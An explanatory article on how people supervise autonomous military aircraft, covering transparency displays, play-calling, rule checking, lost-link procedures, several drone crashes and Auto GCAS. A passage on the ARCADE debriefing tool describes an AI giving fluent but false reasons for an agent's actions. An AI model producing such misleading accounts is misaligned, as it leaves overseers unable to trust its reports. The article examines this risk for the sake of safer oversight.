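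An experiment on a simulated convoy had the opposite result. Software recommended a change of route, and one version of the display added a short reason, such as dense fog in the area. The reason helped people avoid following bad recommendations. Another version also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, and people did worse. The age should matter because fog lifts and enemies move, but the participants may not have known how to use it. A more useful display might draw a circle on the map showing how far an enemy could have travelled since the report.

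Explanations can also help people follow what is going on, though not reliably. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, covers 17 studies. Nine measured situation awareness, which improved in some and did not change in others. One study that found an improvement involved a crewed helicopter working with uncrewed aircraft, a setting close to that of a pilot with wingmen. The researchers added symbols showing the software's reasons, predictions and uncertainties.

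A designer could let operators ask for more explanation when they want it, instead of fixing the amount. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this, the first with 73 students. Each student completed 150 short missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from software that was right 80% of the time.

The software scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and adjusted the scores for conditions such as rain. The simpler display showed the weight of each score. The fuller one added bar charts of the scores, with a symbol for every condition the software had included. If the software had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart. A student could find the mistake by comparing the two, without redoing the whole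 calculation.

When students could choose, they asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions across the two experiments, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Labelling a mission "high risk" made no difference to their choice, but the only risk was losing more of a small cash bonus. Letting them choose didn't make their decisions more accurate than giving everyone the same display. When everyone had to use the fuller display, it made people faster but not more accurate.

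Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these results with those of their earlier experiments on the same kind of task. Overall, the fuller display made people faster and more accurate, reduced the workload they reported and increased their trust. The pooled results therefore still support the earlier findings, but the single null result suggests that the effect on accuracy is small enough to go undetected in one experiment.

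An explanation can also persuade people to accept a bad plan. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which more transparency made people more likely to agree with the software, while correct rejections of its advice stayed the same or fell. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the same bias toward agreement in a study where people became less accurate overall. A neat chart may look like evidence that someone has already checked the plan. Explanations also did not offset the harm from time pressure or other tasks, which is a problem for a fighter pilot who must supervise wingmen while flying.

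A label showing the software's confidence would take less reading than an explanation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, some participants saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This had no overall effect on their accuracy. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, and were no better at telling the two apart. Such a label can still be useful if low-confidence plans are much more likely to fail, but it doesn't show the operator where to look for the fault.

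### Calling a play

Operators may find a plan easier to judge if they already know roughly what it should look like. In a method that Barnes and colleagues credit to Miller and Parasuraman (2007), an operator directs machines by calling a ready-made tactic during a mission, and software fills in the rest. A quarterback in American football similarly calls a play by name, and the team carries out the moves it has practised.

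Suppose an operator calls a play named "scout road", marks the road, sets a 20-minute deadline and orders one drone to stay at base. The planner picks the other drones, their sensors and their routes. Listing every waypoint would have taken the operator longer. Entering only a goal, such as "make the road safe", would have let the planner choose the tactic too.

A play also gives the operator something to check the result against. In "scout road", at least one drone should follow the road, so the operator has reason to question a drone that heads for the coast. Such odd behavior is harder to spot when the planner can use any tactic. But a fixed set of plays won't cover every situation, and an operator may force an unusual problem into a familiar play.

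The US armed services built plays into IMPACT, a research project on defending a coastal base with aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. When someone reported suspicious activity on the shore, the base's defence coordinator suggested a play. The planner then chose vehicles and worked out the best route, and other software monitored progress. The operator could adjust the plan or pick a different option. The display compared the options by fuel use, time to the target and other measures, so the operator could see how much more fuel or time a safer route would take. It did not show the planner's calculations.

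The Air Force Research Laboratory tested plays with professional drone operators. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes the laboratory's FLEX-IT design, which let one person move between flying by hand and calling a play aloud. Nineteen operators saw storyboards and a simulation, and gave favourable ratings and comments, including on how easily they could take control and hand it back. In later 90-minute sessions with several simulated drones, pilots and video-game players still liked the approach but wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use. These opinions show that operators would probably accept plays, but they can't show that plays help people catch bad plans.

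FLEX-IT also had a mode between hand flying and plays, which its designers called the "noodle". The operator used the stick and throttle to bend a line that stuck out from the drone's symbol on the map, and the drone flew along it. People could usually draw a complicated path in under a minute. The researchers estimated how long the paths would take to fly and calculated that drawing them saved 90% of the operator's time. For example, an operator who spends 30 seconds drawing a five-minute path has four and a half minutes for other aircraft.

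That figure applies only if nobody needs to watch the drone after drawing the path. But the noodle helps the operator judge a plan, because it shows in advance where the aircraft will go.

### Checking a plan against written rules

Software finds some mistakes more easily than people do. An operator may miss that one leg of a long route clips a no-fly zone, especially when several aircraft are moving. In *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015) describe an Air Force tool called SPEC that lets operators write a mission's rules in English and then checks a plan against them.

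The check uses *model checking*, a method that engineers developed to verify hardware and software. It works in four steps:

1. The operator writes a rule, such as "never enter the northern zone" or "after the convoy changes route, a drone must look at the new road".
2. SPEC converts the rule into temporal logic, a mathematical language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen.
3. Other software turns the plan into a model with a limited number of states, such as "drone 1 at the bridge, drone 2 refuelling".
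4. The model checker searches the possible sequences of states for one that breaks the rule.

The English stage matters because few operators could write temporal logic themselves. The designers chose convoy escort as their first test case. They asked people experienced in evaluating drone technology to think aloud while working through a difficult escort, in which the route changed and there were too few drones to cover every task. They used the results to decide what the tool needed.

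A check of this kind is independent of the planner's scoring, so it can reject a plan that the planner ranks first. It also applies the same rules to the hundredth plan as to the first. But its results depend on the quality of its rules and its model of the mission. It would not have protected the friendly patrol in the valley unless someone had written a rule about the patrol. A mistake in translating the operator's instructions could also do harm, because "look at the bridge before the convoy arrives" might mean five minutes before or at any time earlier that day. An operator who sees a green tick may assume that the computer checked the plan against the meaning they had in mind.

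### Consent, veto and attention

Someone also has to decide when the software should wait for the operator's approval. Early experiments by Ruff and co-workers favoured management by consent over management by exception for operators controlling up to four aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's later work suggests that the better choice depends on the task, the levels of automation around it and the operator.

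In one experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people took longer over a routing task when it was highly automated, because they checked the imperfect software's work. In a later experiment, people who had seen a series of correct routes from highly automated software then missed an error. Leaving more steps to people required more effort from them but kept them looking at the route, and the software's reliability affected their performance less.

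Mixing levels of automation also caused trouble. Participants first assigned new tasks to drones and then changed the drones' routes to match. They finished each job faster when the two steps had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. In a busier version, people acted on false beliefs about what the software was set to do. This is a drawback of choosing a separate level for every decision, as the four-stage model encourages. On the supply flight described earlier, the operator must approve the route but can only veto the landing spot. A tired operator might wait to be asked to approve the landing spot, and no request would come.

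The laboratory also tried changing the level of automation during a mission. Software took over more of the image analysis when a person's performance fell, and gave work back when it improved. People performed better than with a fixed level, and preferred the changing one. However, the level tended to rise and stay high, because automation itself improved the performance figures and the conditions for handing work back were rarely met. The researchers then made it easier for the level to fall than to rise, and performance still improved.

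A further experiment with 24 people casts doubt on the reason. The level changed according to performance for half of them and at set times for the rest, and the two groups performed about equally well. The changes themselves may have kept people alert, although the experiment was too small to rule out an advantage for changes based on performance.

When people could set the level of automation themselves, they were slightly better at noticing unexpected changes on the display but took slightly longer to analyse images. Highly extraverted people preferred to let the software act unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people preferred it to wait for their consent. Letting operators choose may be harmless for sorting photographs, but with weapons it would make the amount of checking before a shot depend on the operator's temperament, which is a good reason for commanders to set the level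 instead.

### A manual for trained agents

The remedies described so far work best when a planner has reasons or rules that an operator can inspect. A trained agent may have neither, so Search proposes a manual that tells operators how reliable the agent is at each kind of task. The manual would apply to every aircraft with the same kind of software. The Air Force already publishes manuals for missions that many aircraft types perform, such as flight testing and evacuating the wounded. Air Combat Command has also drafted three volumes on flying collaborative combat aircraft, but Search says no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken".

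The manual would first break missions into tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing the release of a weapon, and rate how hard each is for the agent rather than for a person. Before a flight, operators would compare the inputs they expect the agent to receive with those in its training.

Next, the manual would give the probability that the agent will do a task properly in stated conditions. Search suggests a "heatmap" of reliability built from simulator runs. Operators would have to adjust it for live flight, where sensor data may be worse than in training. They would also need to know about software changes, because a bug in the latest update can make even a well-trained agent unreliable.

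The probabilities could help with the decision Search faced when his aircraft made a bad turn. But besides the error rate, an operator needs to know how often the agent's correct turns surprise people. Suppose all of its wrong turns and 4% of its correct ones look surprising.

| Conditions | Turns that are wrong | Surprising turns that are wrong | Override if a missed error would cost more than |
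|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1% | 20% | 4 times the value of a good turn |
| Poor sensor data | 10% | 74% | About a third of the value of a good turn |

When an aircraft turns unexpectedly, the operator should wait longer before intervening on a clear day than on a day when the sensors are working poorly. Operators can't work out how long to wait in the seconds available, so instructors would have to give them simple rules before the flight.

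Measuring how often an agent fails would take many trials. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. They can do that in a simulator, but hardly in live flight, and a software update could force them to start again. Testers will also have the least data on the rare and confusing conditions of combat, where operators most need a figure.

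The last factor in a task's difficulty is the operator's attention. Search says he can fly one drone at a time if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. The manual would therefore rate a task as harder when the agent is likely to need commands more often than the operator can give them. A patrol that is easy for an agent under a ground operator could be difficult under a fighter pilot in the middle of an interception. This rating would apply the idea behind fan-out to the decision on what to delegate.

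Search considered simpler alternatives to a shared manual. Leaders could order units to use the aircraft in certain ways, but he thinks the people who fight with the aircraft should decide what is valuable. An aircraft manual could tell operators to "expect the unexpected", but that is too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, but rules about individual software functions would be too detailed for it. A shared manual would also be quicker to update, since one correction about how agents behave near boundaries could reach every fleet. The manual is only a proposal, so nobody has tested whether it would improve operators' decisions.

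### Debriefing the machine

After a mission, fighter pilots meet to work out what happened and why, but an uncrewed wingman can't take part. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, is building an AI tool called ARCADE for the Air Force unit that experiments with collaborative combat aircraft. ARCADE takes in the plans made before a mission and the data recorded during it, so that pilots can question it as they would a human wingman.

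The idea came from an earlier project at the laboratory. That project began after the laboratory's researchers learned from a Reaper drone unit how much crews rely on debriefings to improve their teamwork. The laboratory has given the experimental unit a prototype to test, and eventually wants the whole Air Force to use it.

Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the ARCADE team, says pilots could find the same answers by studying the raw data. The benefit is speed, which matters because a debriefing may involve dozens of questions. A debriefing also suits explanations better than combat does, because nobody has to act within seconds and pilots can compare an answer with the recording, their own memory and the other crews' accounts.

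But ARCADE adds a second AI system that can be wrong. The team's leader, Andrew Heier, acknowledges that it faces the same problems as public chatbots, including bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. He says the team has made progress on these problems, though Lincoln Laboratory gives no error rate. If a tool answered 95% of questions correctly, pilots who asked 40 questions in a debriefing would get two wrong answers on average, without knowing which answers were wrong.

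Asking why an agent acted is riskier than asking what it did. A recording can show whether the jet turned left at 14:05, but it may not show why a neural network chose to turn. A tool that writes fluent English could still give a reason, such as "to avoid the radar to the north", that fits the facts but has nothing to do with how the network reached its decision. Pilots who believed it would expect the jet to avoid radars next time. Several debriefings could also miss a fault if the tool gave a plausible tactical reason for each bad turn.

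The bar charts in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments were safer in this respect because they showed the software's actual calculation, including its mistakes. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar approach for aircraft, using a diagram of the states an automated system moves through, such as searching, tracking or returning. Operators can view the diagram live or after the mission. This approach works for software with defined states, but not for a neural network.

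Lincoln Laboratory reports no test of whether pilots trust ARCADE too much. The closest evidence comes from the transparency experiments, where explanations usually improved decisions but sometimes made people more willing to accept bad advice. Testers could alter a few of ARCADE's answers before a debriefing and count how many the pilots caught. They would need to include plausible false reasons as well as obvious errors, since pilots are most likely to open the raw data when an answer looks odd.

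## When the person or the machine takes over

A pilot who feels a helicopter lurch can move the stick first and work out the cause afterwards. An operator without flight controls has to understand the problem well enough to pick a command. That takes five steps, shown here with illustrative times:

1. Notice that something is wrong (10 seconds).
2. Diagnose it (10 seconds).
3. Choose what to do (5 seconds).
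4. Send the command (3 seconds).
5. Wait for the aircraft to respond (7 seconds).

A helicopter cruising at 60 metres per second travels 2.1 km in those 35 seconds. A faster data link would hardly shorten the total, because noticing, diagnosing and choosing take up most of it.

Even someone who has flight controls can notice a problem too late. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the crash of an MQ-9, a large American drone. During preflight checks, the crew chief and the pilot missed a gauge showing an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) of 6.5 to 7 degrees instead of −1. Warnings began to flash only when the drone had reached 78 knots, the speed at which it lifts its nose to take off, which left the pilot almost no time to diagnose the problem.

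An operator who notices in time usually has four commands to choose from.

| Command | What the aircraft must still be able to do | When it is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hover or circle, and know where it is | Fuel is low, or an enemy is within range |
| Reroute | Plan a path and follow it | The fault is getting worse |
| Land | Find a safe site and descend to it | There is no safe site within reach |
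| Abort | Whatever the designers made "abort" mean, such as climbing away or going home | The way home is more dangerous than carrying on |

Holding is the only one of these that an operator can sensibly order before diagnosing the problem, because it gives the operator more time. A helicopter that can hover gives more time than a jet that has to keep moving.

All four commands let an operator correct a bad route or landing site. They rely on software to keep the aircraft stable and on its path, so none of them will help if the stabilising software has failed.

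### After a lost link

When the data link fails, the operator can no longer send commands, so the aircraft follows instructions people gave it before take-off or updated during the flight. A typical sequence starts with a short wait, because many interruptions last only seconds. The aircraft then climbs or flies to a point where the link is likely to return, and holds there for a set time. If the link is still down, it flies home or to another agreed airfield and lands.

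The climb helps because the Earth's curve blocks radio signals. Over smooth ground, an aircraft at a height of h metres can reach an antenna at ground level up to about

4.1 × √h kilometres

away. That is 41 km from a height of 100 metres and 130 km from 1,000 metres. Climbing won't help if an enemy is jamming the link, and it may expose the aircraft to radar.

People fix the response to a lost link in advance partly because nobody can approve a new one once the link has gone. Air traffic controllers and other crews also need to know where the aircraft will go so they can keep out of its way. A response chosen by the software at the time might suit the situation better but would be harder for others to predict. MATRIX, the Black Hawk's software, continues to plan and handle unexpected events after a lost link, which could help over a battlefield but would be less suitable near a busy airport.

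A fixed response can also go out of date during the flight. If a storm closes the home base, the operator should change the lost-link instructions while the link still works, even though nothing is wrong with the aircraft. An operator busy with several aircraft could easily forget. If the link drops just as the operator sends a new landing site, the operator may not know whether the order arrived or which site the aircraft will fly to, and may have to send people to both.

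A signal can also trigger a preset response by mistake. On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large, high-altitude American reconnaissance drone, was flying under control when it picked up a flight termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Test ranges use such signals to destroy aircraft that have gone out of control. The drone responded as intended and was destroyed, although nobody involved in the flight had ordered it. FlightGlobal reported that Nellis was outside the zone within which the testers had to coordinate frequencies.

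### A taxi speed nobody checked

Eight months later, another Global Hawk had an accident when it carried out a harmful instruction in its mission plan. *Innovative Development*, a history of the Global Hawk programme, traces the accident to a part of the plan that the crew did not expect to use.

On 6 December 1999 the drone developed a temperature problem in its avionics bay while flying from Edwards Air Force Base in California. An order to return early put it into contingency mode, in which it follows a preset alternative plan. Traffic at Edwards then forced it onto a secondary contingency plan. It landed normally and, according to Liang (2000) in *Air Force*, came to a full stop. Then it suddenly accelerated and veered off the main runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

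The Air Force found that the Global Hawk had received a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots, or about 80 metres per second (Aviation Week, *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*). The plan had the drone accelerate and turn right, as it would after take-off. Nobody had validated the taxi commands for that contingency.

Liang calls the cause a software glitch, while *Innovative Development* calls it a failure of mission planning. Both descriptions could be right if the planning software produced the wrong speed and the people checking the plan missed it. In either case, the aircraft carried out its instructions correctly.

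The planners had a great deal to check. Planning one mission took weeks or months, and the test staff were working on five or more at a time. Their software had to work with an Air Force planning system that was not designed for long flights with hundreds of waypoints. A test squadron that did up to half of the planning said afterwards that it had expected a breakdown. The accident investigators listed a cumbersome planning process, a faster pace and a shortage of trained people as contributing factors.

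Contingency plans multiply this work. Suppose a mission has 200 waypoints, and at each one the planners prepare for three kinds of failure and two possible runways. That makes 1,200 branches, which would take 100 hours to check at five minutes each, and the aircraft will never use most of them. A person is likely to check the main route more carefully than the unlikely branches, even though the aircraft will follow those branches when something has already gone wrong.

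A computer could have checked every branch against a rule such as "never taxi faster than 30 knots". Software like SPEC, which compares a plan with written rules, is well suited to catching such mistakes because a taxi speed is either above the limit or not. After the accident, the programme changed how it validated mission plans. Flight testing stopped until March 2000.

A last-minute intervention would have been difficult. The drone had landed and stopped, so anyone watching had reason to think the risky part of the flight was over. At an illustrative acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it would have travelled 100 metres in 10 seconds, the time assumed in the example above just for noticing.

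### The K-MAX that needed help too soon

In the Global Hawk accident, people could have caught the mistake weeks earlier, but the crew of a K-MAX cargo helicopter in Afghanistan had to catch theirs during the last part of a flight.

On 5 June 2013 an uncrewed K-MAX helicopter left Camp Bastion, a large base in Helmand province, with food for a smaller outpost. K-MAX helicopters had made hundreds of similar deliveries since 2011. A Marine spokesman quoted in KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) said the helicopter was in autonomous mode, delivering to a predetermined location without input from a pilot. But people were supervising it, with a Marine lieutenant commanding the mission and Lockheed Martin contractors operating the helicopter remotely.

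*Why pilots couldn't stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (Lamoth, 2014) describes the crash based on the Marine Corps investigation. The crew expected a headwind of 15 miles per hour near the outpost, but the helicopter met a tailwind. The 2,000-pound load hanging below it in a cargo net began to swing. The crew tried to use the "weathervane" effect, in which the wind helps turn the helicopter's nose into the wind, but this didn't work. The swinging grew worse, and the $11.1 million helicopter crashed on the landing zone without hurting anyone.

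The investigators concluded that the crash was preventable and that the pilots, who were back at Camp Bastion, had intervened too late. People near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and warned the pilots that the helicopter was out of control. The people at the outpost were best placed to notice the problem, but they could not send the helicopter a command themselves.

A simple calculation shows how little time a growing swing can leave. A load on a line of length L swings back and forth in about

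2π × √(L ÷ g) seconds

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a 15-metre line, one swing takes nearly 8 seconds. If each swing is 25% larger than the last, the load goes from 5 degrees to 10 in about 24 seconds, and from 10 degrees to 20 in another 24. (The length, the angles and the growth rate are illustrative.) A crew that first notices the problem at 10 degrees then has 24 seconds to diagnose it, choose a command, send it and wait for a response. At the speeds in the list above, those four steps take 25 seconds.

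The crash had causes beyond the pilots' slow response. According to the investigation report quoted in UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*, the aircraft could not recover by itself because of "its insufficient programming" and the worsening conditions. The designers had in effect left the crew to handle this failure, and the crew had an inaccurate forecast and no warning from the people who could see the load. The investigators recommended better communication with ground observers and more training in handling a swinging load. At a minimum, they wanted crews to learn to point the helicopter into the wind during an automatic descent and to monitor its pitch and the weight of its load closely.

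Better software could also have reduced the need for a rescue. An aircraft that measures the wind and the movement of its load can stop the approach when either exceeds a limit, before the swing becomes large. The operator would then have plenty of time to decide whether to authorise another attempt from a different direction.

### Failures below the operator's level

The YFQ-42A, General Atomics' collaborative combat aircraft, crashed on 6 April 2026 because of a fault that its operator's commands could not have corrected. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) says the jet crashed at about 1 p.m. after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. No one was injured, but the aircraft was a total loss.

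A joint review by General Atomics and the Air Force traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation" of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, and technical authorities approved the changes. Defense One (2026) reports that test flights resumed on 20 May, the day before the company announced it.

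An autopilot uses weight to calculate how fast the aircraft must fly. At a given angle of attack, lift rises with the square of speed, so the speed needed to support the aircraft rises with the square root of its weight. If the jet is 10% heavier than the autopilot's estimate, it has to fly about 5% faster than the autopilot calculated.

The centre of gravity is the point at which the aircraft would balance. The farther back it is, the less stable the aircraft is and the more its nose moves for a given movement of the controls. If an autopilot's calculation puts the centre of gravity too far forward, the autopilot may correct too strongly, then correct its own correction. Soon after take-off, an aircraft is low and slow and has little room to recover. General Atomics does not say which way its autopilot's calculation was wrong, so the jet may not have crashed this way.

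Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy software, which is separate from the mission autonomy software. An operator who noticed the problem could have ordered the jet to hold, reroute, land or abort, but the faulty autopilot would have had to carry out the order.

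Giving the operator a stick might not have helped either, because the computers that carry out stick movements on a fly-by-wire aircraft may use the same wrong weight. A remote pilot could have taken over only if the designers had provided a way to fly the jet that didn't depend on the faulty calculation, and if the pilot had acted within seconds.

In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander attributed the fault to a new high-performance autopilot that his company had developed for this aircraft. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters, described the crash as "failing forward" and said the programme had identified a risk and learned from it. It is better to find such a fault over a desert with nobody aboard than in combat. But unlike a pilot's error, which affects one aircraft, a fault like this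 one affects every aircraft that shares the software and can ground a fleet for weeks.

An earlier accident also began below the level that people were supervising. On 21 June 2017 a Global Hawk broke up near Lone Pine, California, on a ferry flight from Edwards to Beale Air Force Base. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* puts the break-up about 49 minutes after take-off. Air Force Times' *Faulty nav data caused drone to enter fatal dive break apart* (2018) reports that the contractor crew had switched off two of the drone's four navigators, which was standard procedure. One of the other two began to produce bad data. The drone did not detect the bad data, rolled nearly upside down and dived too fast to recover.

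When two instruments disagree, software can detect that one is wrong but not which one. With three, it can use the two that agree. If bad data puts the aircraft into a dive, the number of instruments left on may therefore matter more than the skill of the crew, who have to notice the bad data, identify its source and respond before it is too late to recover.

### When the machine overrides the pilot

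In some emergencies the machine is more likely than the person to act in time. A fighter pilot may fly into the ground in an undamaged aircraft after losing consciousness in a hard turn, becoming disoriented or concentrating too long on a target. Such accidents account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map to work out whether a collision is imminent. If it is, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last instant. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system.

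The last instant depends mainly on speed and on how steeply the aircraft is diving. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards, because the rest supports the aircraft's weight. The height lost before the aircraft levels out is roughly

v² × (1 − cos d) ÷ (4 × g) + v × sin d × t

where v is the speed, d is the angle of the dive and t is the time before the pull begins. At 200 metres per second, with one second to roll the wings level, the figures are:

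| Dive angle | Height the software needs | Height needed if a pilot takes 3 seconds to react first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | About 240 metres | About 540 metres |
| 60 degrees | About 680 metres | About 1,200 metres |

This simplified calculation assumes flat ground, but it shows why a warning alone would be a poor substitute. To give the pilot time to react, the warning in a 30-degree dive would have to sound at more than twice the height. Pilots who practise low-level attacks would then hear it on many dives they were about to pull out of anyway, and might learn to ignore it. A warning also wouldn't help an unconscious pilot.

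Waiting until the last instant also reduces the risk of overriding a pilot who knows what they are doing. Air Combat Command's design rule is that Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Earlier in the dive, the pilot may still intend to pull up, and the system would spoil a good manoeuvre by taking control. By the time it acts, hardly any competent pilot would still be diving on purpose.

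The rule matters because pilots need to trust the software. If it often pulled the aircraft up when there was no danger, pilots would have good reason to override it or switch it off, and they would lose its protection when they needed it. If it never interrupts them needlessly, they can leave it on without having to judge during a dive whether it is right. Pilots could still come to rely on it too much and fly lower than they otherwise would, and a count of lives saved can't show whether this happens.

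JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the latest count, from a Lockheed Martin executive, as at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats. The company's web page has the same totals, but it describes fitting the system to the F-35 in June 2019 as a future plan, so the count may be out of date and the real number may be higher.

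Deciding whether a pilot would otherwise have died also takes judgement, though sometimes the decision is easy. Lockheed Martin describes a student with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. As his F-16 headed for the ground, the software rolled it upright and began to pull up. The student then came round and pulled harder. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the test squadron met a trainee from an allied country who had survived in the same way.

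The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. If that estimate and the 75% figure are both right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

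Auto GCAS has one aim that nobody disputes, because pilots almost never want to hit the ground, and good information about how to achieve it, because the terrain stays where the map shows it. Its success therefore doesn't mean that software should override people more generally. An override that stopped a helicopter from landing on a steep slope would be harder to justify, because a commander might accept the risk to save a casualty. Even Auto GCAS depends on precise navigation, and bad data like that of the 2017 Global Hawk could make it pull up needlessly or fail to pull up when it should.

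### Do operators need to know how to fly?

Armed forces would like to train operators quickly, because pilots are expensive to train and a soldier at a supply point knows better than a distant pilot what the unit needs. The National Guard sergeant directed a Black Hawk after less than an hour's training, which suggests that entering tasks is easy to learn. In early April 2026, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew Anduril's YFQ-44A on several sorties from Edwards. They were not engineers or test pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but some may have been ordinary pilots.

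Training in manual control may even get in the way. In *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues compared a supervisory control interface, in which people gave a drone high-level tasks, with an enhanced form of teleoperation, in which they steered it remotely with some help from software. People with the supervisory interface tended to complete more tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

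The researchers also used hidden Markov models to study how people chose their actions. These statistical models infer states that can't be observed directly, such as a person's current strategy, from a recorded sequence of actions. For example, a long run of small steering corrections might suggest that someone is controlling the drone by hand, and a pause after a new destination that they are monitoring it. Using these models, the researchers found that people trained in both methods were worse at finding the right action at the right time than people trained only in supervisory control.

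One explanation is that people who know two methods lose time deciding which to use, or steer when they should leave the drone alone. They may also have had more to learn. The result concerns adding a second method to a short training course, so it doesn't show that pilots with years of practice make worse operators. Zhou and colleagues leave the role of trust to later research.

The best argument for using pilots as operators is that operators matter most when the software fails, which is also when an hour's training prepares them least. An operator who has never flown may not know that a tailwind makes a helicopter harder to handle near the ground, or that a swinging load can bring it down. The K-MAX investigators advised turning into the wind, which is the kind of thing a helicopter pilot learns early. But the same accounts describe the people operating that K-MAX as pilots. They tried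 to turn it into the wind, but they lacked accurate information and time.

"Flying skill" includes both steering an aircraft by hand and understanding how it behaves. An operator with no flight controls can't steer by hand, but understanding the aircraft can help them diagnose problems and choose commands. Instructors can teach much of this understanding without teaching anyone to fly. A course for cargo helicopter operators could cover wind, slung loads, fuel and the signs of common failures, with practice in a simulator where the software makes mistakes.

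Knowing how to fly would have made little difference in the other accidents. Someone checking the Global Hawk's mission plan in 1999 needed to notice its absurd taxi speed of 155 knots, which takes patience more than piloting skill. For the YFQ-42A, the skills of the engineers who wrote and tested the autopilot were the useful ones. Pilots may also bring a habit that doesn't suit trained agents. Search, the test pilot, warns that pilots tend to treat any surprise as a malfunction.

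Whether pilots are worth their cost depends on how many more aircraft they would save. Suppose an army makes 1,000 supply flights a year, and one in 500 develops a problem that will destroy the helicopter unless the operator solves it. If briefly trained operators solve 40% of these problems and pilots solve 70%, using pilots saves 0.6 helicopters a year. At the price of the lost K-MAX, that is worth about $6.7 million. If pilots solve only 45%, it is worth about $1.1 million. Demonstrations in which little goes wrong can't show which figure is more accurate. The calculation would also be very different with passengers aboard.

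The case for pilots is much stronger when someone in the cockpit is expected to take the controls. A safety pilot has to fly by hand at the most difficult moment, perhaps after hours of watching the software fly well. Manual skill fades without practice, so as the software improves, an air force has to be more deliberate about scheduling flights that pilots fly by hand.
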